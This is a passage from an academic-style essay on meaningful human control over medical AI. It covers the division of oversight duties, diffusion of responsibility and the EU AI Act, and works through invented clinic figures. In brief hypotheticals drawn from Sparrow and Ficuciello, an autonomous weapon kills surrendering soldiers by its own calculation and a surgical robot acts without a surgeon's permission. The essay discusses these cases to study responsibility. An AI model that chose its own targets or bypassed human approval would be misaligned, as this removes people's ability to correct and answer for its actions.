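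A duty to secure control is of little use until we know whose duty it is. Hille and colleagues divide the work into enabling control, exercising it, and evaluating whether people have or had it. The texts they reviewed assigned these tasks to different people. Designers were most often named as enablers (19 passages), followed by legislators (six) and researchers (four), while clinicians were most often described as exercising control. Evaluation received much less attention. The review singles out the executive branch of government as an evaluator, but it appeared in that role in only two passages.

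To see how the division could work, return to the hospital with the overnight scan reader. After the patient's death, it tests the software properly and arranges for a radiologist to be on call at home. The duties might then fall as follows:

| Party | Enabling control | Exercising control | Evaluating control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Disclose known weaknesses and let users see the image behind each result | Correct or withdraw faulty versions | Compare errors across hospitals |
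| Regulator | Set conditions for sale and use | Restrict or suspend unsafe software | Investigate serious incidents |
| Hospital | Test the software on its own scans, train staff and pay for the on-call radiologist | Switch the software off if it becomes unreliable | Audit results and response times |
| Clinicians | Tell the hospital if they lack the time or training to supervise | Call the radiologist if a result does not fit the patient; the radiologist can overrule it | Report errors and near misses |
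| Patient | Describe symptoms and correct the record, if able | Ask for a human reading | Complain or ask for an explanation |

The entries for the patient are mostly opportunities that others should provide. Someone who arrives at night struggling to breathe can hardly have a duty to supervise the hospital's software. For everyone else, duties are divided according to what each party can do. The doctor on duty can see that the patient's lips are blue but cannot know that the software failed last week in another city. The developer can know about that failure but cannot see the patient.

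Evaluation needs particular care because missed diseases are among the normal results. Suppose the software reports 50 of 1,000 scans as abnormal and 950 as normal, and ten of the normal results are wrong. If the hospital audits only the 50 abnormal results, it will find none of the ten errors. If it also checks 95 of the normal results at random, it can expect to find one.

European law already divides some of these duties. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not leave human oversight to individual clinicians alone. For high-risk systems, providers must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively, and organisations that deploy it must assign competent, authorised staff and give them adequate resources.

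Xu and colleagues also warn against confusing control, oversight and final authority. Control is the immediate ability to intervene on an output, oversight is the wider set of arrangements for governing a system, and final authority is formal responsibility for the clinical decision. In the overnight case, the doctor on duty may have final authority over treatment, but she depends on the radiologist for control over the reading and on the hospital for oversight. If the hospital stopped paying for the radiologist, she would keep her authority but have no good way to correct the software.

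Gong (2025) would instead assign responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. This would cover a manager who cut the night radiologists to earn a bonus, but apparently not one who did so only to shorten waiting times. It might even cover a patient who chose the software to get a quicker result, which seems unfair if the hospital never told her about the software's weaknesses.

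Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose that people who use an autonomous machine to pursue their goals lend it their right to act. In a hospital, it is unclear who counts as the user. If it is the doctor on duty, she would answer for software that she did not choose and whose readings she cannot check. Dividing responsibility according to what each person can do avoids this result.

### When responsibility becomes diffuse

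Giving duties to so many people also creates a risk that each will expect someone else to act. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, take the term "diffusion of responsibility" from social psychology, where the best-known example is the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency in a group may all fail to help because nobody feels responsible enough. Kiener worried that "responsibility abundance" might leave too many people to question after a harm, but the bystander effect can mean that nobody prevents the harm.

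Bleher and Braun's example is a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. On an ordinary tumour board, specialists from different fields discuss a patient and agree on a treatment plan. The digital version is a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions. It compares the patient's data with earlier cases, scores each treatment option and lists similar patients. Its scores therefore reflect what doctors have tended to choose, which may not be what worked best.

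In one of their scenarios, the system recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy for a patient whose health makes surgery dangerous. The physician may disagree, but she follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before. The patient suffers serious harm, to which the physician, the hospital, the developers and the system's supplier all contributed. If the training data were biased, the fault might lie in decisions that other doctors made years earlier.

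Hospitals had overlapping responsibilities long before AI. In Germany, the head physician is legally responsible for a department, while the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can also sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Bleher and Braun therefore do not treat diffusion as a disaster. It can lead people to share responsibility more fairly, and it produces a responsibility gap only if they manage it badly. They suggest three ways to manage it:

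- **Controllability:** Designers should build in ways to monitor the system and intervene, and should revise them as circumstances change.
- **Participation:** Patients, clinicians and others should help to shape the system and have a place to raise concerns about it.
- **Fault management:** Hospitals should expect errors and provide clear rules on liability, ways to complain, and support for both patients and staff. Those involved might also pool the financial risk.

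Participation could make the problem worse, since it involves more people, each of whom might leave a fault for the others to deal with. A hospital could prevent this by naming one person to confirm that everyone else has done their part and to suspend the system if anyone has not. This person would need the authority to suspend it, but not the ability to read scans or repair software.

Such an arrangement is easiest to make when a hospital deliberately introduces a system. Xu and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI tools often enter clinical work gradually, without a formal decision to deploy them. A doctor might first use a chatbot to tidy her notes, then to summarise a patient's history, and eventually to suggest a diagnosis, though no one has bought a medical system, tested it or assigned the duties of control. The hospital then has to find out which tools its staff are using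 before it can fulfil the duty.

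## Why a controllable system may still be wrong to use

Suppose the hospital with the overnight scan reader has fulfilled every duty of control. It has tested the software on its own scans, trained the night staff, put a radiologist on call and named someone who can suspend the software. If a patient is harmed, there are people who can answer for it. The hospital may still be wrong to use the software, for example because it could have afforded a night radiologist who would have missed fewer collapsed lungs.

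### The labelling gap

Hille and colleagues make this point at the end of their review of medical writing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a system is under meaningful human control.
2. Whether it is responsible to use the system in a particular setting also depends on the institutions there and on wider moral views.
3. The system could therefore be under meaningful human control even though using it was irresponsible.
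4. Calling a system controlled cannot replace an ethical assessment of its use, or a public debate about it.

They use the term "labelling gap" for cases where people skip the assessment and treat the label "meaningful human control" as a justification for using the system. In a blog post about the review, Hille and colleagues call this "MHC-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. They do not object to the label itself, since it can prompt designers to think about where people should be able to intervene.

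The argument depends mostly on its second step, which they support only briefly. They point out that medicine already has decision-making procedures, liability rules and an ethical framework, which give patients, relatives and staff certain rights. For instance, if a hospital's patients are entitled to a second opinion, replacing the second doctor with software takes away something they were entitled to, however well the staff control the software.

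Hille and colleagues conclude that control and "the attribution of responsibility" are different forms of evaluation, but "responsibility" can mean two things here. Using a system responsibly means using it well, whereas being responsible for an outcome means being open to blame for it or owing others an explanation. Their argument separates control from good use but not from responsibility for outcomes, for which they accept that control may even be necessary. The argument therefore supports the claim that control does not make a system's use permissible.

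### The commander's unlawful attack

Hille and colleagues say that control without responsible use is conceivable, but they do not describe a case in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes one. A commander has an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, such as the ban on attacking civilians. She knows this but uses the weapon in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and she succeeds.

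The tracing condition holds because she understands the weapon and her position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the tracking condition also holds, because the weapon responds to the features of its surroundings that matter for her plan, even though it ignores many others. They conclude that she is culpable. They consider meaningful human control necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient.

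The commander's control makes her position worse. She might have had an excuse if the weapon had malfunctioned, but it did what she wanted, so she has none. Her control also does not make the attack lawful.

A health insurer might use software to decide who receives rehabilitation after a stroke, and set it to refuse the patients whose care would cost most. The managers understand the software thoroughly, and one of them reads and signs every refusal. This gives them a very high degree of control, but the refusals are still wrong if the patients need the care and are entitled to it.

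Real systems can also serve a questionable aim efficiently. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. They report the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's criticism that the software counts as efficient if doctors prescribe fewer opioids, even if patients who lose their medication become seriously mentally ill, turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different spheres of life have their own standards. They object that this judges NarxCare by cost-efficiency in a sphere where patients' well-being should come first. Giving managers more control over the score would not help if they kept the same aim.

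The commander and the insurer have bad aims. Most hospitals want to help their patients, but good intentions do not make a system's use permissible either.

### Judging an act and judging a person

Moral philosophers distinguish whether an action is permissible from whether the person who does it deserves blame. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon connects permissibility with deliberation. Someone deciding what to do asks what counts for and against each option, and her motives are not usually among these considerations. Her motives affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of her action, which includes what it reveals about her attitude to other people, and blame is a response to that meaning.

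Suppose two surgeons perform the same necessary operation equally well, one to help the patient and the other only for the fee. Both operations are permissible, though we may think less of the second surgeon. Some philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, according to which it can be wrong to cause a harm intentionally even when it would be permissible to cause the same harm as a side effect. But they can still distinguish wrong actions from blameworthy people.

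One of the two questions calls for a justification of the action, and the other for an excuse for the person. A paramedic who breaks a patient's rib while restarting his heart has a justification, but the nurse with the wrongly filled vial has only an excuse.

Lack of control can excuse a person who acts wrongly, but it does not make the action right. Following Fischer and Ravizza, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list several things that can deprive people of the control that responsibility requires, including powerful drugs, brain damage, phobias, addiction and threats. Pointing out that people control a system therefore does not justify using it. It shows only that they could not plead lack of control if the use turned out to be wrong.

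Whether an act is permissible may still depend on what people know. Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) adapts a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor can choose between three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. One will relieve it partially. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Zimmerman argues that she ought to give the drug that brings partial relief, even though she knows one of the others would be better.

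On this view, whether a hospital may use a system depends on the evidence the hospital has, not on how things turn out, though most of that evidence is about what will happen to patients. A doctor who can recognise and correct errors makes a system safer, so good control is one reason to use it, which the hospital has to weigh against other reasons. Whether a hospital may ever use a system that nobody controls is a separate question.

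### One tool in two clinics

An invented example shows how two clinics can have the same control over a tool but differ in whether they should use it. A rural clinic and a city clinic each have 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have a serious eye disease. Both are considering a tool that examines photographs of the eye and finds 425 of the 500 cases, or 85%. In each clinic, a general practitioner would supervise the tool, with the same training, the same time for each result and the same power to overrule it. She would know the tool's limits and accept that she had to answer for its use. The 85% already accounts for any errors she corrects.

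Without the tool, the city clinic can find far more cases than the rural one. Specialists find 95% of the cases among the patients they examine. In the city they examine everyone, so they find 475 of the 500 cases. They rarely visit the rural clinic, so they examine only 40% of its patients. If those patients are as likely to be ill as the rest, they include 200 of the clinic's 500 cases, and the specialists find 190.

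| | Rural clinic | City clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom specialists examine | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases that specialists find | 190 | 475 |
| Cases that the tool finds | 425 | 425 |
| Effect of replacing specialists with the tool | 235 more cases found | 50 fewer cases found |

Replacing the specialists with the tool would help patients in the rural clinic but harm those in the city. Control is the same in both places, so it cannot explain the difference. With these figures, the tool finds more cases than the specialists only if the specialists examine fewer than about 89% of patients (0.85 divided by 0.95).

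The rural clinic also has a better option than replacing its specialists. They could keep examining 4,000 patients while the tool checked the other 6,000, where it would find 255 of the 300 cases. Together they would find 445 cases, 20 more than the tool would find alone.

Finding a case is useful only if someone can then treat it. Suppose the tool also wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, or 475 of the 9,500. It would then flag 900 people in total, fewer than half of them ill. If the rural clinic could not arrange further tests or treatment for so many people, some of the benefit would be lost.

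None of this settles who deserves blame. Suppose the city clinic's manager replaced the specialists because a careful study had found that they detect only 80% of cases. Zimmerman could say she acted permissibly, given her evidence. Someone who judges actions by their actual results would say she acted wrongly but had an excuse. Both could agree that she is not to blame, and that she should bring the specialists back if the clinic's own records show that they detect 95%.

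The reverse can happen in the rural clinic. Suppose its manager expects the tool to miss more cases than the specialists do, but buys it because the seller has promised him a bonus. He is wrong about the tool, and his patients do much better with it. Zimmerman has argued elsewhere that people can be blameworthy without doing anything wrong, and this manager seems to be an example. He deserves blame for being willing to harm his patients, even though the clinic should keep the tool.

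### Consent, fairness and fit

A tool that finds more cases may still be wrong to use on a patient who does not want it. Patients normally have a say in their treatment, unlike people attacked with an autonomous weapon. Hille and colleagues note that patients, relatives or staff may rule out a treatment because of their values, and that people differ in how much control they need. A rural patient might prefer to wait months for a specialist rather than use the tool. If she is competent and understands the risk, the clinic should respect her choice, even though the tool would probably help her.

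Patients need information to give consent, including information about control. Ficuciello and colleagues, in a paper on surgical robots quoted by Hille and colleagues, write that the surgeon's power to override the robot may be crucial to how a patient judges the risk, especially when the robot is new and there are no reliable statistics about how it will behave. Human control can therefore give a patient a reason to consent to an operation, but it cannot replace her consent.

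Fairness also matters, and average accuracy can hide unfairness. Suppose that in each clinic, 400 of the 500 ill patients belong to an ethnic majority and 100 to a minority. The tool finds 90% of cases in the majority and 65% in the minority, which still makes 425 in total. The specialists are equally good at diagnosing both groups. If the city clinic switched to the tool, it would miss 20 more cases in the majority and 30 more in the minority. The minority would therefore account for 60% of the additional missed cases, although it makes up only a fifth of the ill patients.

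The rural clinic faces a harder choice. Its specialists find 38% of all cases in each group, so the tool would help both groups, but it would help the minority much less. Someone who cares most about the worst-off patients would probably use the tool. Someone who thinks a public clinic must serve all groups equally well might first ask the developer to improve it. But while the clinic waited, it would miss 27 cases in the minority that the tool could have found. This may be what Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination, where weighing the reasons does not settle what to do.

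Unfairness can also come from what a system measures. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that decided which patients in the United States should receive extra care. The algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate their needs, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because they had faced unequal access to care. Even if a manager had understood the algorithm perfectly and had full power to overrule it, the clinic would still have distributed care unfairly unless she used that power to correct the bias.

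A clinic also has to ask whether its patients resemble the people the developer tested the system on. Suppose the tool's 85% detection rate comes from tests on fairly young people, while many of the rural clinic's patients are old and have cataracts, which blur the photographs. The tool might do much worse there, but it would still find more cases than the specialists if it detected more than 38%. In the city, it would have to detect more than 95%. How much of a mismatch a clinic can accept therefore depends on what else it can offer its patients.

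Even if the tool works equally well everywhere, a smaller share of the people it flags will be ill where the disease is rare. Suppose only 100 of a clinic's 10,000 patients were ill. The tool would correctly flag 85 of them and wrongly flag 495 healthy people. Only about one in seven of the people it flagged would be ill, compared with almost half in the original example. The doctor would have the same power over each result, but a much larger share of her flagged patients would face needless worry and further tests.

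Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that consulting patients, even when done well, guarantees neither justice nor control. Patients may hold back their reasons, or designers may discard reasons that do not fit how they see the problem. A clinic could then say it had consulted its patients even though those reasons had no influence on the system.

### Could bad use mean a lack of control?

A defender of the tracking condition could reply that the city clinic's tool is not under meaningful human control. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio include patients' reasons among the relevant ones in medicine. The city's patients have a strong reason to want specialists, who would find 50 more cases. If the clinic uses the tool, their care does not respond to that reason, so tracking fails. If every wrong use of a system ignores some relevant reason,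 no system can be both under meaningful human control and wrong to use. Control and permissible use would then not be separate questions, and the third step of Hille and colleagues' argument would be false.

This objection is serious, partly because the scholars it is aimed at have said things that support it. Hille and colleagues hold that patients' existing rights help set minimum requirements for control, which suggests that a hospital that violates those rights lacks meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that the tracking condition is not morally neutral, because deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow. They also let the required level of responsiveness vary with the setting, so a critic could say that finding 85% of cases satisfies the tracking condition in the rural clinic but not in the city.

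Whether the objection works depends on whose reasons the system must track. If only the reasons of the people who deploy it count, then the commander has control of her weapon, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, and whether a system is under control remains a separate question from whether it is right to use. But patients then learn very little from knowing that a system is under control, because a hospital can have this kind of control whatever its aims are.

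Defining control by people's motives also loses the support of the theory behind the tracking condition if, as Veluwenkamp (2022) argues, guidance control means responding to good reasons and not to whatever motives someone has. The definition would then need a different argument. One advantage of the definition is that a motive always belongs to a particular person, so tracking can help identify who is responsible.

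Suppose instead, as the objection requires, that every reason that really counts is relevant, including the patients'. The civilians in the commander's case have an overwhelming reason not to be attacked, and her weapon does not respond to it. The weapon would therefore fail the tracking condition, and she would lack meaningful human control. If responsibility required such control, she would escape blame *because* her attack was wrong, which is absurd.

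A defender can avoid this result by dropping the claim that responsibility requires tracking. Veluwenkamp lets tracing alone settle who is responsible and keeps tracking as a separate requirement that the system respond to the right reasons and facts. The commander is then responsible because the attack traces back to her, even though her weapon fails to track the reasons against attacking. But this brings back the two questions as separate conditions. Both are called "meaningful human control", though meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other.

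Veluwenkamp gives an example of why we need both. We could define a weapon as being under meaningful human control whenever it chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Minimizing casualties is a worthy aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, this definition would not help us find out who was responsible.

Counting every reason also has a practical drawback. A hospital could not know whether it had meaningful human control until it had compared the tool with the alternatives and dealt with consent, fairness and fit. The label would then be accurate, but the hospital would already have done the assessment that the label was supposed to summarise. Meanwhile, a hospital that had checked only whether doctors could overrule the tool might still claim to have meaningful human control.

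A compromise is to count only the reasons relevant to the system's task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest something similar when they write that a self-driving car can be under meaningful human control even if it cannot follow the moral norms of nursing. On this view, the eye tool would have to respond to signs of disease, and its users to a patient's refusal, but whether the clinic should employ specialists would be outside the tool's task. The tool could then be under control in both clinics and still be wrong to use in the city.

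This compromise requires someone to define the task, and they may do so in a self-serving way. The insurer could claim that its software's task is to limit spending and that patients' needs are therefore irrelevant. To reject this claim, we need a view of what medical software is for. Still, the compromise is probably the most useful approach for a hospital. The hospital can check whether staff can supervise a tool before deciding whether it should buy the tool, and it has no reason to treat a good result on control as permission to go ahead.

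### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires more than human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, which covers oversight, supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, interpret its results, overrule it and stop it. Other articles set requirements for risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

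The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that these requirements address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by outsiders. An eye tool that doctors could easily overrule would still break the law if it were too inaccurate.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The 2028 date, a year later than originally planned, applies to most medical AI because Annex I includes the laws on medical devices and on diagnostic tests of samples such as blood.

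MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, wanted manufacturers to meet the high-risk requirements through medical device law alone. Lawmakers adopted this approach for machinery but not for medical devices.

There are exceptions. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device is high-risk under Annex I only if an outside body has to assess it. Most AI devices need this assessment, but manufacturers can certify some low-risk ones themselves. Annex III also covers some medical uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Software for such a use seems to face the earlier date, even if it is also a medical device.

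Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old scan reader for years without Article 14 applying.

The amendment also weakened the Act's requirement that organisations ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop this knowledge. A night doctor who does not understand a scan reader's weaknesses cannot oversee it well, even if its designers have given her every means of intervening.

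The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The European Commission can limit particular requirements of the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025, it also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

Even when the high-risk requirements apply in full, they mainly concern the product. The rules on data do require developers to consider the setting where they intend a system to be used, so a poor fit with the local population could count against it. But the requirements do not make a clinic compare the system with the specialists it would replace. The eye tool could meet all the requirements in both clinics, and the city clinic would still find 50 fewer cases by using it.

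## Whether a system may be used when no one has meaningful control

The eye tool shows that good control is not enough to make a system's use permissible. Whether a lack of control makes its use wrong is a separate question. Some medical devices already act without anyone approving each action. An implanted defibrillator, for example, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, often when the patient is far from any doctor. But doctors choose the settings that trigger it, and engineers understand how it works, so it may well satisfy both tracking and tracing.

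A system can therefore lack a supervising clinician and still be under meaningful human control in the philosophers' sense. Medical writers who oppose full automation mostly object that no clinician supervises the system, whereas the best-known argument about autonomous weapons is that no one is responsible for what they do.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the command of an artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine makes no mistake. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we could put on trial. His argument runs as follows:

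1. It is permissible to use a type of weapon only if we can typically hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible for it either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons.

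The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. The programmers also could not predict or control what the weapon would choose after learning from experience, much as parents do not control their grown children. The officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, as she would by firing artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish her for its choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible.

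Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. If nobody is responsible for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Nobody could enforce the laws of war without identifying those who break them. He allows for accidents, so one death for which nobody is responsible does not make a weapon impermissible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

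Sparrow's argument concerns future machines that have something like their own goals and values. He thinks weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical problem, and that the officer remains responsible for them. Software that reads scans has no goals of its own in this sense, so by the same reasoning the hospital that chose it would remain responsible for using it, even though nobody can predict which scans it will misread.

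Sparrow also doubts that human approval solves the problem. He describes a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire, but relies on a display where a computer has already labeled other aircraft as friend or foe. The deferential radiologist was in much the same position. If Sparrow's argument ruled out automated medicine, it would also count against much advisory software.

He later moderated his view of the wider debate, concluding in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the theoretical case against autonomous weapons was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify prohibiting them.

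### Does the first premise hold in medicine?

A drug might save 50 of every 10,000 patients who take it and kill one through an allergic reaction that no test could have predicted. Nobody would be to blame for that death, or for almost any other death the drug causes. Prescribing it would still be permissible. If the first premise means that someone must be open to blame for each death, medicine has never met that standard.

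Drugs and weapons differ in ways that explain this. A patient who risks an allergic reaction to a drug also stands to benefit from it and can refuse it, whereas a soldier under attack gains nothing from the weapon and has not agreed to its use. Hille and colleagues add that failing to act in medicine often has severe consequences for the patient. A clinic that rejects a system because nobody controls it may have no alternative to offer the patient.

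Some medical systems put one person at risk for the sake of others. Triage software may move a patient down the queue so that someone else can go first, and an insurer's software may refuse treatment to save money. The patient who loses out gets nothing in return and usually has no say. Sparrow's premise is more plausible in these cases, because a patient put at risk for others seems entitled to have someone answer for the decision.

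His point about relatives applies to medicine generally. The family of a patient who dies after a missed diagnosis deserves to know what happened and why. But Kiener argues that people can owe such an answer even for harm they could not control. Sparrow requires only that "someone should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". A hospital could accept responsibility by agreeing in advance to explain errors and compensate patients. Sparrow would object to punishing a doctor for something she could not control, but explaining and compensating are not punishments.

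The premise therefore supports a duty to have someone ready to answer, especially where patients bear risks for other people, but not a general ban on medical systems that nobody controls.

### The case against fully automated medicine

In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) consider four arguments against leaving medical decisions entirely to machines and find that two fail. One of these two is that the systems cannot be perfectly reliable because they learn from data that people collected and labelled. Verdicchio and Perin reply that some systems already appear to be more accurate than trained professionals.

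The other is that medicine is partly an art and needs human creativity. For example, doctors made the first COVID-19 diagnoses in northern Italy after a decision to depart from the current guidelines. But machines can also do surprising things. In 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat a champion with the help of a move that nobody expected. Verdicchio and Perin doubt that this was real creativity, but they do not base their argument on a difference between human and machine creativity.

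Verdicchio and Perin base their argument instead on security and explanation. An attacker can reverse the system's result by changing a few pixels in a scan, too slightly for a person to notice. Patients also have a right to an explanation, which they need in order to consent. Verdicchio and Perin conclude that a doctor must take an active part in every decision and be able to explain how the system reached its result.

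The security argument supports having radiologists read scans themselves more than it supports having them approve the software's reports. After an attack, a radiologist who reads the scan may still see the tumour, but one who only approves the report will probably approve a false one. Hospitals also have to weigh the risk of an attack against the errors that people make every day.

The argument from explanation counts against opaque systems whether or not anyone supervises them, because supervising a black box does not help a doctor explain it. Verdicchio and Perin accept this, and think that black boxes which allow neither control nor explanation should be prohibited. But the argument does not apply to a system that works alone and gives reasons people can follow.

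They also consider the comparison with treatments that work for unknown reasons. They reply that doctors can usually give patients some evidence about an ordinary treatment, even if it is incomplete, whereas a black box offers no causal explanation of its results. This difference is real, but a clinic can also tell patients how often a black box is wrong and for which kinds of patients. That may be enough for many patients to decide whether to use it.

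Under Verdicchio and Perin's "principle of confidence", a doctor may rely on a system as she relies on colleagues to do their jobs, unless there are concrete signs of a mistake. She must contradict the system if she has serious doubts about it, and she cannot simply trust it for a purpose its certification does not cover. Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that she may have to examine a result to notice that anything is wrong. If she relies on the system without examining its results, most patients will get the same decision they would have got without her.

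### The internal morality of medicine

A more recent argument starts from what medicine is for. The physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma held that medicine has an "internal morality", a set of moral rules that follow from its purpose, the good of the sick person. According to Pellegrino, a doctor must ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient.

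*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI can help with the first two questions but argues that only a clinician can answer the third, because it requires three kinds of responsibility that a machine cannot bear. A clinician has to justify applying general knowledge to a particular person, respond to that person's suffering, and use practical wisdom to recognise when a standard treatment would be wrong. The paper concludes that hospitals may use AI only under meaningful human control.

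They propose five requirements for such control:

- Clinicians can override the system when its advice conflicts with the patient's values or their own judgement.
- Hospitals do not force clinicians to follow the system, or make disagreeing with it much harder than agreeing.
- Clinicians can trace and, as far as possible, understand how the system reached its result.
- Patients know when clinicians are using AI, and what its risks and limits are.
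- Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use in each case.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues think it would be unprofessional for doctors to reject a tool without a reason if it has been shown to reduce errors. But they hold that a tool's accuracy only obliges doctors to consult it, not to defer to it.

Practical wisdom helps with some medical decisions more than others. Suppose a radiologist and a system disagree about whether 100 tumours are malignant, and the system turns out to be right about 80 of them. If the radiologist cannot tell which 80, she will make 80 mistakes by following her own judgement and 20 by following the system. Practical wisdom does not help her find out whether a tumour is malignant, but it does help her and a frail 90-year-old patient decide whether he should have a biopsy.

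*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that society gives doctors discretion in their professional decisions only so that they can serve patients better, whereas patients may make choices about their own lives that others find unreasonable. It may therefore be right to limit doctors' discretion if another method would serve patients better. But the paper argues that doctors still need discretion because of the limitations of today's systems, and that doctors may reject a recommendation if they have arguments that it is not best for the patient.

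Omeljančiuk and colleagues also define control in a way that makes their conclusion easier to reach. They say the EU's AI Act concerns whether a system is safe to operate, while meaningful human control concerns whether its use is appropriate for a particular patient. If control includes appropriate use, then using a system without control is wrong almost by definition. They still need to show that a clinician must be present for the use to be appropriate, which is doubtful for patients who would otherwise see no clinician.

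### Permissible if someone takes responsibility

Lang and colleagues defend the use of black-box systems, provided that clinicians, hospitals and developers together fill the resulting responsibility gaps. The more a system outperforms people, the stronger the moral reason to work with it or even defer to it.

Lang and colleagues do not think that accuracy is enough. They discuss a comparison with factories, where a buyer may agree to accept batches with up to 2.5% defective goods. By analogy, a 2.5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that diagnoses cancer, and nobody would have done anything wrong when it failed. They object that this assumes a practice is morally acceptable if it meets the usual standard. They give the same reply to people who point out that doctors' judgements and the workings of some drugs are also hard to explain. In their view, these comparisons reveal possible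 double standards but do not show that the gaps are harmless.

Lang and colleagues' condition cannot be sufficient by itself, because a hospital that used a very inaccurate system would still harm its patients, no matter how sincerely it apologised or how much it paid them. They assume throughout that the system improves care, so their conclusion is best read as applying only to systems that do.

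It is less clear whether the condition is necessary. Suppose a system would save 20 lives a year in one hospital, but its developer refuses to investigate errors. The developer is behaving badly, but the patients it would save still have a strong reason to want the system. The hospital should first try to require the developer's cooperation by contract, or buy from another supplier. If it can do neither, refusing the system would uphold the principle, but 20 more patients would die each year. Those who use such systems therefore seem to have an important duty to meet the condition, but one that does not always outweigh the benefit to patients.

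### When there is no time for control

Speed can also be a reason to give up control. Ficuciello and colleagues generally want surgeons to control surgical robots, but they ask whether this is always good for the patient. If a robot can plan and act faster than a person, it might be better for the robot to start by default and for the surgeon to have a brief chance to stop it.

Ficuciello and colleagues then consider removing even that chance. When an aneurysm, a weak bulge in a blood vessel, bursts and bleeds severely, the first task is to stabilise the patient. A robot working inside the blood vessel might do this faster than a surgeon could, and the patient might die while it waited for her approval. Under what they call "restricted unconditional autonomy", the robot would choose its strategy and carry it out without permission, but only for a limited task and not for a whole operation.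 They present this as speculation, and no robot had this level of autonomy when they wrote in 2019. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) again identifies emergency surgery as an area where control and the patient's benefit may conflict.

Under this exception, the surgeon gives up control during the procedure, but the hospital can still decide beforehand which patients qualify, test the robot and set the conditions under which it acts, as doctors do with an implanted defibrillator. The exception holds only if waiting for the surgeon would harm patients. If a robot needed ten seconds and a surgeon needed a minute to confirm the plan, the hospital would have to know how many patients would die from the delay and how many wrong plans the surgeon would stop.

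Microsurgery raises a similar problem outside emergencies. Only a few surgeons can join the smallest blood vessels by hand, so robots could allow less experienced surgeons to offer these operations. But Ficuciello and colleagues point out that only the experts might be able to supervise the robot properly. If so, requiring expert control would remove much of the benefit. They suggest training as a possible solution but leave open whether it would work.

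### Acceptable risk as the test

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would judge all these systems by the risk they pose to others. They describe Sparrow as a "fatalist", someone who thinks we may have to give up autonomous machines because nobody can be responsible for them. They reply that people can reduce the risk by closing control gaps, so fatalists are wrong to assume it must be too high.

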